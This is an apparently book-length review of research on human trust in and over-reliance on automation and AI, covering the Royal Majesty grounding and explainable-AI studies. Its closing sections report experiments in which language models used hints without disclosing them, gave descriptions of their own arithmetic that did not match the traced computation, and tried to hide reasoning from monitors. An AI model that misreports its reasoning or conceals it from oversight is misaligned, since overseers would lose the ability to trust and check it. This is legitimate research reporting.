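*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) tested the effects of warmth and of tailoring the conversation to the user. Participants said whether they approved of an expert's recommendation, talked to a chatbot, and then decided again. In every version of the experiment, between 38% and 44% of them switched from approval to rejection. Of the kinds of trust measured, only trust in the chatbot's competence predicted the final decision, with a standardised coefficient of 0.21 (zero means no link), compared with 0.48 for the participant's original opinion. People who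 knew more about AI relied on the chatbot more. The switching rates do not show whether this reliance was a mistake, because that depends on whether the expert or the chatbot was right.

People may also rely on a language model they say they distrust. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students relied heavily on AI answers even though they said they had little trust in them because of invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics. They trusted human experts more but relied on them less, which the researchers attributed to social barriers that make experts harder to approach than software. The interviews cannot show how common this pattern is, but they show how convenience can outweigh trust when people decide where to get an answer.

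Because of such gaps, *Beyond AI Literacy* argues for measuring trust, reliance and dependency separately. It describes a questionnaire by Hou and colleagues on how people use generative AI while solving problems. They developed it from the answers of several hundred people and checked it on further samples. The answers fell into four patterns: reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative. Two people who trust a model equally and accept the same number of its answers could score very differently if only one of them checks the answers first.

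## Why people rely on automation too much or too little

Researchers call it complacency when people who trust automation check it so little that they miss faults they could have caught. Other people reject a system that performs better than they do. Small changes in a task can lead people from one error to the other.

### Monitoring automation that seldom changes

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simple simulator for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's detection rate was constant for some participants, at either 87.5% or about 56%, and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others.

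After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability caught about 33% of the malfunctions that the automation missed, compared with about 82% for those whose automation varied in reliability. High reliability cannot be the whole explanation, because the constant group included people whose automation missed nearly half of all malfunctions. Perhaps the changes in reliability prompted people to keep checking.

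When people only had to watch for malfunctions, they caught them very well, regardless of how reliable the automation was. So they could read the gauges, but stopped looking at them when other work competed for their attention. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found the same dependence on workload across many experiments. It also found complacency in both experts and beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not cure it.

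Neville Moray, who had helped run the pasteurisation experiments, objected to the word "complacent". An operator with several instruments can look at each one only some of the time, and so will miss some faults even with the best possible schedule. In his view, researchers could call an operator complacent only if they had worked out how often the operator should have looked, and few had done so.

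### Why rare failures are harder to catch

Moray's objection also helps to explain why a better aid can make each of its remaining failures harder to catch. Let q be the chance that the aid is wrong about an item, M the harm that a check would prevent if it is, and c the cost of the check in time and attention. Checking is worthwhile when

q × M > c

If engineers make the aid fail a tenth as often, the benefit of each check also falls to a tenth, so a busy operator has good reason to attend to other tasks.

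The absence of an alarm is also evidence that nothing is wrong. Suppose a fault occurs in one minute out of ten, and an alarm sounds for 94% of faults and never sounds falsely. In a minute without an alarm, the chance of a fault is only about 0.7%. An operator who relaxes during such minutes will nearly always be right, but will miss most of the faults that the alarm missed.

People are worse at spotting things that seldom appear, even when they are looking for them. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with a search task resembling baggage screening. Searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Operators also lose skill because, as Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied process control, pointed out in 1983, automation takes away the everyday practice they need for when they have to take over.

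A more reliable aid can still give better results overall, even if the operator catches a smaller share of its errors. Suppose an aid handles 1,000 items and gets 90% of them right, and the operator catches 80 of its 100 errors, so 20 get through. If a new version gets 99% right and the operator catches only three of its ten errors, seven get through. Even if the operator caught none, only ten would. But the operator is not an independent safeguard, because the share of errors they catch fell as the aid improved. A designer who assumed that the operator would still catch 80% would have expected only two errors to get through.

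### Errors of omission and commission

Researchers divide automation bias into errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because no alert sounded, and errors of commission, in which they follow a wrong instruction despite evidence against it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) by comparing people with and without an aid. Skitka gives more detailed results in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on this line of research.

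Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. At the same time, they had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 such events. Half the students had an aid that announced events and gave instructions on what to press. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right.

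The table shows the average number of events handled correctly. The figures in the middle rows are calculated from the averages and totals that Skitka reports.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction from the aid | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

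Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while those without it missed 3%. Students with the aid also followed 65% of the six wrong instructions, though the correct information was on the same screen, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

Over all 100 events, students with the aid did better than those without it. The published abstract reports the opposite, which is true only of the 12 events on which the aid failed. The aided students gave about 11 more correct responses than the unaided students on the 88 ordinary events and about six fewer on the other 12. They would have been better off without the aid if a mistake on one of those 12 events did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on an ordinary one.

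The students underrated the aid, estimating on average that it was right about 81% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Their errors were associated with a different belief, that the aid allowed them to offload responsibility for the map and the gauges. A survey would have found that they trusted the aid too little, even though their button presses showed that they followed its mistakes too often.

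Skitka then tried several remedies on 144 more students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second crew member did not reduce either kind of error, and neither did telling people that they must verify the aid's instructions or adding the word "Verify" to each one. Training that described the two kinds of error cut errors of commission from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but had no effect on errors of omission. The second crew member also had multiplication problems to do, as a stand-in for a co-pilot's other duties. A partner with nothing else to do might have helped more, but in most control rooms and command posts the second person also has other work.

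Professionals make these errors as well. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced graded 82% and 46% correctly. The experiment did not test how well the radiologists graded without suggestions, so some of the gap may be due to right suggestions helping them. Even so, wrong suggestions still misled the most experienced radiologists, though less often than the least experienced.

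Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that the term "over-reliance" can mislead because it suggests that the user is at fault and that the remedy is something like training. People may miss a problem because the aid has changed how they search, or because the display makes a failure hard to see, and training does not address all of these causes.

### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

The *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 and ran aground near Nantucket Island the following night with 1,509 people on board. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million. In its accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the ship's navigation error to an antenna cable that came loose about 52 minutes after departure.

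Without the antenna, the ship's GPS receiver could not use satellite signals. It switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its compass heading and speed without accounting for wind or current. The receiver chirped for one second and displayed the small letters "DR" and "SOL". It was in the chart room behind the main console, and nobody had connected it to a louder alarm. The autopilot's makers had not programmed it to recognise the signal that marked the data as invalid, so the autopilot kept steering by that data. Wind and current pushed the ship sideways at only about half a nautical mile an hour, but after a day and a half the ship was 17 miles off course.

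Each of the crew's usual checks depended on the same faulty source. The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but took that position from the GPS. An alarm was supposed to sound if the GPS position differed from the autopilot's own estimate by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS had switched to dead reckoning, both estimates came from the same compass and speed sensor, so they agreed almost exactly. A separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, was working and showed the right position when the ship grounded, but the officers treated it as a backup in case the GPS failed. The depth alarm could have warned them perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding, but someone had left it at its harbour setting of zero.

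In the early evening, the chief officer saw an object on the radar where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy that marked a wreck. Glare prevented him from confirming it by eye, and he saw no need to because the displays showed the ship on course. The next officer on watch never saw the second buoy marking the lanes, but told the captain that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". When lookouts reported red lights that should not have been there, and later blue and white water straight ahead, he acknowledged both reports but took no action.

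The GPS had been reliable for three and a half years, and the NTSB thought this might have led the officers to conclude that they no longer needed a second source. It named their over-reliance on automation as part of the probable cause, together with poor training, deficiencies in the design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the warnings he received. The officers had stopped looking at the part of the display that showed "DR". Opacity was not the problem, because they had seen "DR" before, knew what it meant and could have understood this failure at a glance.

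### Losing confidence after seeing an error

On the *Royal Majesty*, nothing drew the officers' attention to the error until the ship ran aground. By contrast, the 2015 experiments in which Dietvorst and colleagues found algorithm aversion made errors obvious. In the first experiment, some participants saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model, each followed by the correct answer. They then chose whether to use the model's forecasts or their own for all ten forecasts that could earn a bonus.

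The five experiments had more than 2,300 participants. People who had seen the model err avoided it even when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts, so self-confidence cannot fully explain their choice. The researchers' explanation is that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

People also gave reasons for preferring human forecasters. They thought algorithms were more consistent and better at avoiding obvious mistakes, but humans were better at learning from their errors and recognising exceptions. Humans can sometimes recognise exceptions that a formula misses. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts whether someone will go to the cinema this week. Anyone who knows that the person has just broken a leg should overrule it. But Meehl also found that formulas generally predicted better than experts did,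 and people who look for exceptions tend to find too many of them. In the 2015 experiments, people had no extra information that could reveal an exception, because they saw the same information the model used.

If people dislike algorithms partly because they can't intervene, giving them a little control might make them more willing to use one. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to estimate how 20 real students had ranked on a maths test. They could use a model that they knew was off by an average of 17.5 percentiles. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles and 73% when they could change ten of the 20 forecasts by any amount.

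People who could adjust all of the model's forecasts changed them by less than five percentiles on average. Estimates that people made without the model were nearly 19 percentiles away from the model's. The option to adjust therefore kept people much closer to the model, which was more accurate than they were, and their accuracy improved. In a later experiment, people were about as willing to use the model when they could adjust its forecasts only slightly as when they could adjust them more. In another, people who could adjust the forecasts stayed confident in the model even after seeing it make mistakes.

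This remedy suits numerical forecasts better than identifications, because an officer cannot slightly adjust a label such as "missile launcher". The nearest equivalent is to let the officer overrule the software. In the maths-test experiment, people with ten chances to do this used 8.5 of them on average, and in combat each one could matter a great deal. A feeling of control also may not be desirable if it makes people comfortable with software they should not trust.

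### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. In one experiment, participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice, and guessed again. Everyone got the same advice, but some heard that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. The researchers measured how far each person moved:

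weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

On average, people gave advice a weight of 45% when it was labelled as an algorithm's and 30% when the same advice was labelled as other people's. A weight of 45% means that someone who first guesses 60 kg and is then advised "80 kg" settles on 69 kg. The pattern also appeared in forecasts of how high songs would rank in the charts and of how attractive one person would find another. Fellow academics expected the opposite when the researchers asked them to predict the result.

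The two groups of experiments differ in at least three ways that matter.

| | Dietvorst and colleagues, 2015 | Logg and colleagues, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Experience of errors | Some participants saw the model's mistakes | Participants did not see the algorithm's mistakes |
| Decision | Use one forecaster for all the paid forecasts | Revise one's own answer after advice |
| Alternative to the algorithm | Usually one's own judgement | Usually other people's advice |

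The lack of feedback probably explains much of the conflict, since the 2015 paper acknowledges that people may trust an algorithm they have never seen perform. Logg and colleagues also found that people's preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was their own estimate rather than another person's. In that comparison, some of what looks like distrust of algorithms may be people's confidence in their own judgment.

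Reliance also depends on the kind of decision. In earlier studies that Logg and colleagues cite, people relied on friends more than on recommendation software for books, films and jokes. People who imagined themselves as patients were more likely to follow a doctor's recommendation to have an operation than a computer's. In 2025 Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues pooled 163 studies and found that people tend to prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and do not think the decision needs to take account of the individual. Identifying a vehicle in an image seems to meet both conditions, at least until people see the software make mistakes.

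Algorithm appreciation can coexist with underuse. If two estimates are unbiased and their errors independent, the most accurate combination gives the advice a weight of

s² / (s² + a²)

where s is the typical size of the person's own error and a that of the advice. If the advice is typically half as far off as the person's guess, its weight should be 80%. Someone who gives an algorithm 45% and a human adviser 30% prefers the algorithm and still relies on it too little. In the last experiment, professionals who made forecasts in their jobs gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, and their accuracy suffered for it.

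### The illusion of understanding human decisions

Opacity has played little part in the findings described so far. The model that people rejected was a statistical formula its makers could read, and the aid in Skitka's experiment gave simple instructions that anyone could check against a gauge. People would therefore misjudge automation even if engineers could inspect all of it. Two teams tried to isolate the effect of opacity, and both found that people hold algorithms to a standard that human decisions do not meet.

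Romain Cadario, Chiara Longoni and Carey Morewedge published six studies of medical AI in 2021. To test how well people understood a skin cancer diagnosis, they used a method that psychologists had developed for everyday devices such as zips and toilets. Participants rated how well they understood the decision, tried to explain it step by step, and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell when they found how little they could explain, and fell more for a doctor's decision than for an algorithm's, because they had overestimated their understanding of the doctor more.

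This illusion made people less willing to use the algorithm, because its opacity was obvious to them while they overestimated how well they understood human decisions. A short description of how the algorithm worked made people feel that they understood it better and more willing to use it. In a field test with about 14,000 ad views, online advertisements for a skin cancer app also attracted more clicks when they included such an explanation.

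Andrea Bonezzi, Massimiliano Ostinelli and Johann Melzner reported the same illusion in 2022 for other decisions, such as predicting whether an offender would commit another crime. They attribute it partly to projection, because people more readily assume that another person makes a decision the way they would than that an algorithm does. Their work independently supports the 2021 finding, but it is not an exact replication because they studied different decisions.

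Projection is sometimes reasonable. A commander who has never asked an analyst how she recognises a launcher can still guess that she will do worse in fog or after a night without sleep, because the commander would too. This kind of guess may fail for a neural network, which can make errors in clear daylight that no person would make. People may therefore have some reason to feel that a human is more predictable, even when they cannot explain the human's decision.

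Both teams mostly measured how well people felt they understood a decision and whether they were willing to use an algorithm, and clicking on an advertisement is very different from acting on a diagnosis. A description that makes people feel they understand an algorithm would presumably do the same for a bad algorithm, so it could increase the use of poor software as well as reduce the neglect of good software.

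### Confident wording from language models

Language models can feel less opaque because they answer in ordinary sentences. A person who speaks fluently and without hesitation about a subject often knows something about it, so listeners have some reason to treat confidence as a sign of knowledge. That inference is unsafe with a language model, because its wrong answers can be just as fluent as its right ones.

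In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues asked participants to read a language model's answers to multiple-choice questions and estimate how likely each was to be right. When the model used its usual wording, participants overestimated its accuracy. The model's internal probabilities were also a better guide to which answers were right than the participants' estimates were. Longer answers made participants more confident but no better at telling which answers were right.

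The researchers then changed the wording so that each answer began by expressing a level of confidence that matched the model's internal probability. People's estimates became more accurate, and they got better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. This works only if the internal probabilities are informative, which they often are on multiple-choice questions. Good probabilities are harder to get for long answers that make many claims.

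Small differences in how a system words its answers can affect how much people rely on them. In a 2024 study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with access to answers from a simulated AI search engine. When those answers contained phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with them less often and got more of the questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect. Participants accepted some hedged answers and rejected others, but a system that hedged every answer would not help users decide which ones to check.

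Training in the use of AI does not fully protect people from its errors. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a course on AI diagnosed six written cases using a language model's recommendations. The researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations given to half the doctors. Those doctors scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the others. Because no doctors worked without recommendations, the trial cannot show how much of the difference came from receiving bad advice and how much from missing good advice.

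People can also fail to benefit from a language model that has the right answer. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave nearly 1,300 members of the British public medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. On their own, the models, which dated from 2024, identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, and did no better than a control group that used their usual methods, such as a search engine. Some left out important symptoms. Others received the right suggestion along with wrong ones and did not pick it.

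## Whether explanations help people decide when to rely

Explainable AI research tries to supply reasons for the outputs of opaque systems, on the assumption that people who see these reasons might be better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. If software labelled a vehicle as a launcher, for example, an officer could reject the label after learning that it was based on a shadow, or accept it with more confidence after learning that it was based on launch tubes.

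An explanation can help an officer decide when to rely on a system only if it is faithful, meaning that it matches what actually produced the output. The officer also has to be able to check it against the image or their own knowledge, with less effort than doing the task without help. These requirements often conflict. Nobody could check a printout of every weight in a network, even though it would be perfectly faithful. A short paragraph of plausible reasons is easy to read but may have little to do with how the network reached its answer.

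### Kinds of explanation

Some models are small enough that people can understand them without a separate explanation. One example is a formula that prices a flat by adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) gives the decision tree, a branching series of simple questions, as a common example of a model whose steps a person can follow by hand.

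For larger models, engineers often calculate feature-importance scores, which estimate how much each part of the input affected the output. One popular program, LIME, works roughly like this on an image:

1. It makes many copies of the image, each with some patches blanked out.
2. It runs the network on every copy and records the score for "launcher".
3. It fits a simple formula that predicts the score from which patches were visible, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original.
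4. It highlights the patches that raised the score most.

If blanking out the vehicle's roof lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.30, and blanking out the ground lowers it only to 0.85, the program highlights the roof. Other methods calculate how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, and display the result as a heat map called a saliency map.

Software can also explain by example, showing the training images that the network treats as most similar to the new one. If these images all show trucks parked in mud, the officer has a reason to doubt the label "launcher".

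Many displays show a confidence figure, which may serve the same purpose as an explanation. The figure is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that answers marked 80% are right about 80% of the time. Neural networks are often overconfident, and engineers correct this by comparing the networks' scores with their results on examples left out of training. The correction may fail when conditions change. Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues showed in 2019 that networks' confidence becomes less reliable as images become less like the training data.

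A language model can write out its reasoning in ordinary sentences, which are easier to read than any other kind of explanation but also harder to compare with what happened inside the model.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should use a readable model from the start. An explanation of a black box is usually a second, simpler model that imitates it. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the black box, so the imitation must be wrong in some cases. If it matches the black box 90% of the time, a user cannot tell whether the current case is in the other 10%.

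The imitation can also match the black box's outputs while using different information. A model that predicts arrests from age and criminal record might not use a defendant's race. Because race is correlated with both, an imitation could reproduce the model's predictions fairly well from race. A judge would then read a false account of why the model had rated a defendant as dangerous.

Saliency maps have a different weakness, because they show where a network responds but not what it responds to. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a dog yields essentially the same map of evidence for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". Julius Adebayo and colleagues reported a more basic fault in 2018. When they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, some methods produced nearly the same maps as before, so those maps could not have shown much of what the network had learned.

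Rudin's main practical example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and a judge who doesn't know this cannot allow for it properly. A three-rule model based on age and past crimes predicted arrests equally well.

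Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate when the data are meaningful quantities, such as age or number of arrests. When she helped predict failures in New York's electricity grid, different methods performed within 1% of each other. The larger gains came from reading the results, finding errors in the data and correcting them.

The objection is much stronger for images and language, where the inputs are pixels or words and no simple set of rules comes close to a neural network's accuracy. *Interpretable machine learning* accepts that models built for readability sometimes predict less accurately. Rudin acknowledges the large gains from neural networks in vision, but argues that engineers can build some readability into them. In 2019 she and colleagues described a network that identifies a bird by matching parts of the picture to parts of training pictures. In 2021 Adrian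 Hoffmann and colleagues showed that such a network may treat two patches as similar when a person sees no resemblance.

Rudin's argument therefore works best for tasks like scoring an intelligence report on a dozen known factors, and less well for finding launchers in satellite images. London's reply from medicine still applies, because a less accurate model can lead to deaths. Even when a readable model is just as accurate, it may not help the person using it.

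### What people did with a model they could read

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this on 3,800 people in four experiments. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model. Some could see its formula, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight facts about each flat. Everyone saw the same flats, and the versions gave the same predictions for nearly all of them, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

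In the first experiment, people who saw the two-factor formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-factor model without seeing its formula. On ordinary flats, people in every group would have done better by accepting the model's predicted price.

The last flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected the estimate less than people who couldn't. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In a later experiment, they warned people about the unusual combination of rooms, and showing the formula no longer did any significant harm.

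These participants were lay people who were paid a fixed fee and had little time to learn the model. The researchers, however, used the formula to work out which flats the model would misprice. An engineer looking for a model's weaknesses before it enters service is in much the same position as the researchers, while an officer who has to judge one image after another is closer to the participants.

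### Why better scores can mislead

Earlier studies often reported that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in those studies the AI alone was more accurate than people, with or without its help. In one study, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time on their own and 75% of the time with an AI and its explanations, while the AI alone scored 87%.

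An explanation can produce this kind of improvement merely by persuading people to accept more advice. Suppose software answers a yes-or-no question about each of 100 images and is right about 90. If an explanation makes people accept ten percentage points more of both the software's right and wrong advice, they gain nine correct answers and lose one. Their score rises by eight points, although they are no better at spotting mistakes. The gain disappears if following wrong advice is nine times as harmful as rejecting right advice.

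Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were favourable, or answered logic questions from law-school admission tests. Participants who had the AI's help saw its answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation, which was either highlighted words or a short argument. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People who saw only the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw highlighted words scored 88%.

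Explanations did not help significantly more than the confidence figure in any of the three tasks. They generally made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Explanations written by a person did no better, so the result can't be due only to poor machine-made explanations.

Everyone who had the AI also saw its confidence, so these results don't show how much the confidence figure itself helped. Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues tested that in 2020 by asking participants to predict people's incomes. Participants followed the AI more when its stated confidence was high, as they should, but seeing the confidence didn't make their final decisions more accurate. Knowing that the software's confidence is low helps only if the person can do better than the software on those cases.

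### When checking is cheap

If people skip explanations because checking them takes too long, an explanation that is quicker to check should reduce over-reliance.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this idea by giving 731 people mazes to solve. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI named the right one 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted. When the AI's answer was wrong, the path went through a wall.

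In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance, because checking whether the path crossed a wall was much faster than solving the maze unaided. Written directions such as "left, left, up" contained the same information but did not help, because people had to trace them square by square.

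In one version, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. The group was very small, but the result suggests that people seldom follow advice when its fault is obvious. In another of the experiments, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct answer.

The maze is an unusually favourable case because a path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the answer is right, even if the AI found the exit in some other way. Software that labels a vehicle cannot provide an equivalent proof. A highlighted roof directs the officer's attention, but the officer still has to recognise a launcher. Software might help more by showing evidence the officer can judge independently, such as a clearer image from another sensor, than by describing how it works.

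### Deciding before seeing the advice

Designers can also make people think before they accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Its explanation included a list of the ingredients it had recognised. When the AI was wrong, the list left out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, so people could have noticed the error by comparing the list with the photograph.

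Some participants saw the advice and explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to request the advice. The researchers call these three designs cognitive forcing. They found no significant differences between them and combined their results. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
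|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong answer | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Correct over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing people to think reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Their overall score barely changed. Since a quarter of the questions had wrong advice, the averages imply that people in the forcing groups were right about 67% of the time when the advice was right, compared with about 72% for the others. Rejecting right advice more often cancelled most of the gain from rejecting wrong advice. Forcing people to think could still be worthwhile where identifying a false target is much worse than missing a real one.

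People's opinions of the designs were a poor guide to which one best protected them from bad advice. Those who trusted and liked the system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. An armed force that chose a display by asking operators which they preferred might pick the one that led them to accept the most wrong advice.

The flat-pricing study also supports deciding first. In its third experiment, people priced all the flats before learning about the model, and those who then saw its formula were as good at correcting its bad predictions as those who didn't. Making their own estimates first may have helped them notice the odd layouts. But deciding first takes time, and a team reviewing thousands of targets a day would lose much of the speed that led it to adopt the software.

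### What 106 experiments show together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of individual scores. A value of 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

| Comparison | Hedges' g |
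|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, when people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, when the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

So an AI usually improved people's results, but when it was more accurate than they were, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment with an AI that was right 73% of the time on two tasks. With its help, people went from 55% to 69% at spotting fake hotel reviews, still below the AI's own score, and from 81% to 90% at classifying birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

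Neither explanations nor confidence figures made a significant difference on average. This is consistent with the maze results, because an average over many tasks can obscure a benefit that appears only when checking the explanation is much easier than doing the task. Vaccaro and colleagues found very large differences between studies, and had too few studies to test such combinations of explanation and task.

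The evidence is also thin in places. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) found only 97 papers from five years of research that tested explanations on people. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, reviewed 96 papers on matching trust to a system's ability and found no field studies. Their review left out studies that showed only that an explanation had raised trust, because more trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it.

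### DARPA's explainable AI programme

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, made the largest military effort to solve this problem. It planned its Explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, 2021). *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) lists questions that a user should be able to answer about a system, including "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?" Research teams developed models that were easier to read and ways to display explanations, while psychologists studied what makes an explanation effective (Gunning and Aha, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*).

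DARPA's announcement of the programme included a chart in which accuracy fell as models became easier to explain. Rudin objected that the chart was not based on data and that it encouraged researchers to give up on readable models before trying them.

The programme's user studies largely agree with the civilian experiments. Gunning and colleagues report that people preferred systems that explained their decisions, but that explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need them. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also cancel its benefit. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong and in unusual cases, a more encouraging result than Bansal's group found. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), by participants in the programme, describes how hard it was to correct users' mistaken ideas of how AI works and to measure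 whether an explanation had helped. The programme produced many methods, but no general way for a user to know when to trust a neural network.

### Whether written reasoning matches what a model does

Since DARPA's programme ended, the most common explanations people see have become those that language models write themselves. Many models now write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues tested an early version of this in 2023 by giving models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern.

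Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar experiment in 2025 on models trained to reason at length. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one answer. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had evidently influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about 25% of these cases, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that the reasoning discloses what influenced the answer.

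A hint like that is an especially hard test because a model can use it without writing anything down. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that written reasoning is more revealing when a model cannot do the task without it. In their experiments, models given such tasks struggled to hide what they were doing from a program that read the reasoning. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could follow rules about the reasoning itself, such as working through a genetics question without the word "chromosome". The models had little ability to do this in those tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied about 3% of the time in its reasoning and 62% of the time in its final answers.

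It is therefore reasonable for engineers to look for problems in long tasks, such as planning an operation in many steps, by reading the model's reasoning. This is less informative for quick identifications. If a model can label a vehicle without first writing out its reasoning, a justification given with the label may have been written afterwards to fit the answer.

### What interpretability research can show an engineer

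Interpretability researchers study the inside of a network directly. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, handled particular prompts. They replaced parts of the model with a more readable approximation, mapped which features influenced which others, and changed some of those features in the original model to see whether its output changed as predicted.

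The researchers asked the model to add 36 and 59. It estimated the rough size of the sum and found the last digit in parallel, then combined the two results to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one, which did not match the computation they had traced.

The same work shows that these methods are far from ready for routine inspection. The researchers said they gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even prompts of tens of words took hours to understand. In the same year, a Google DeepMind team found that a popular tool for extracting readable features was worse at detecting harmful requests than a much simpler statistical method, and gave the tool lower priority.

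OpenAI researchers led by Leo Gao tried an approach closer to Rudin's, training small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero, so each unit had few connections. They could then isolate the few parts responsible for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of mark. But these models needed far more computation than ordinary ones of the same ability, and were much less capable than the models people use.

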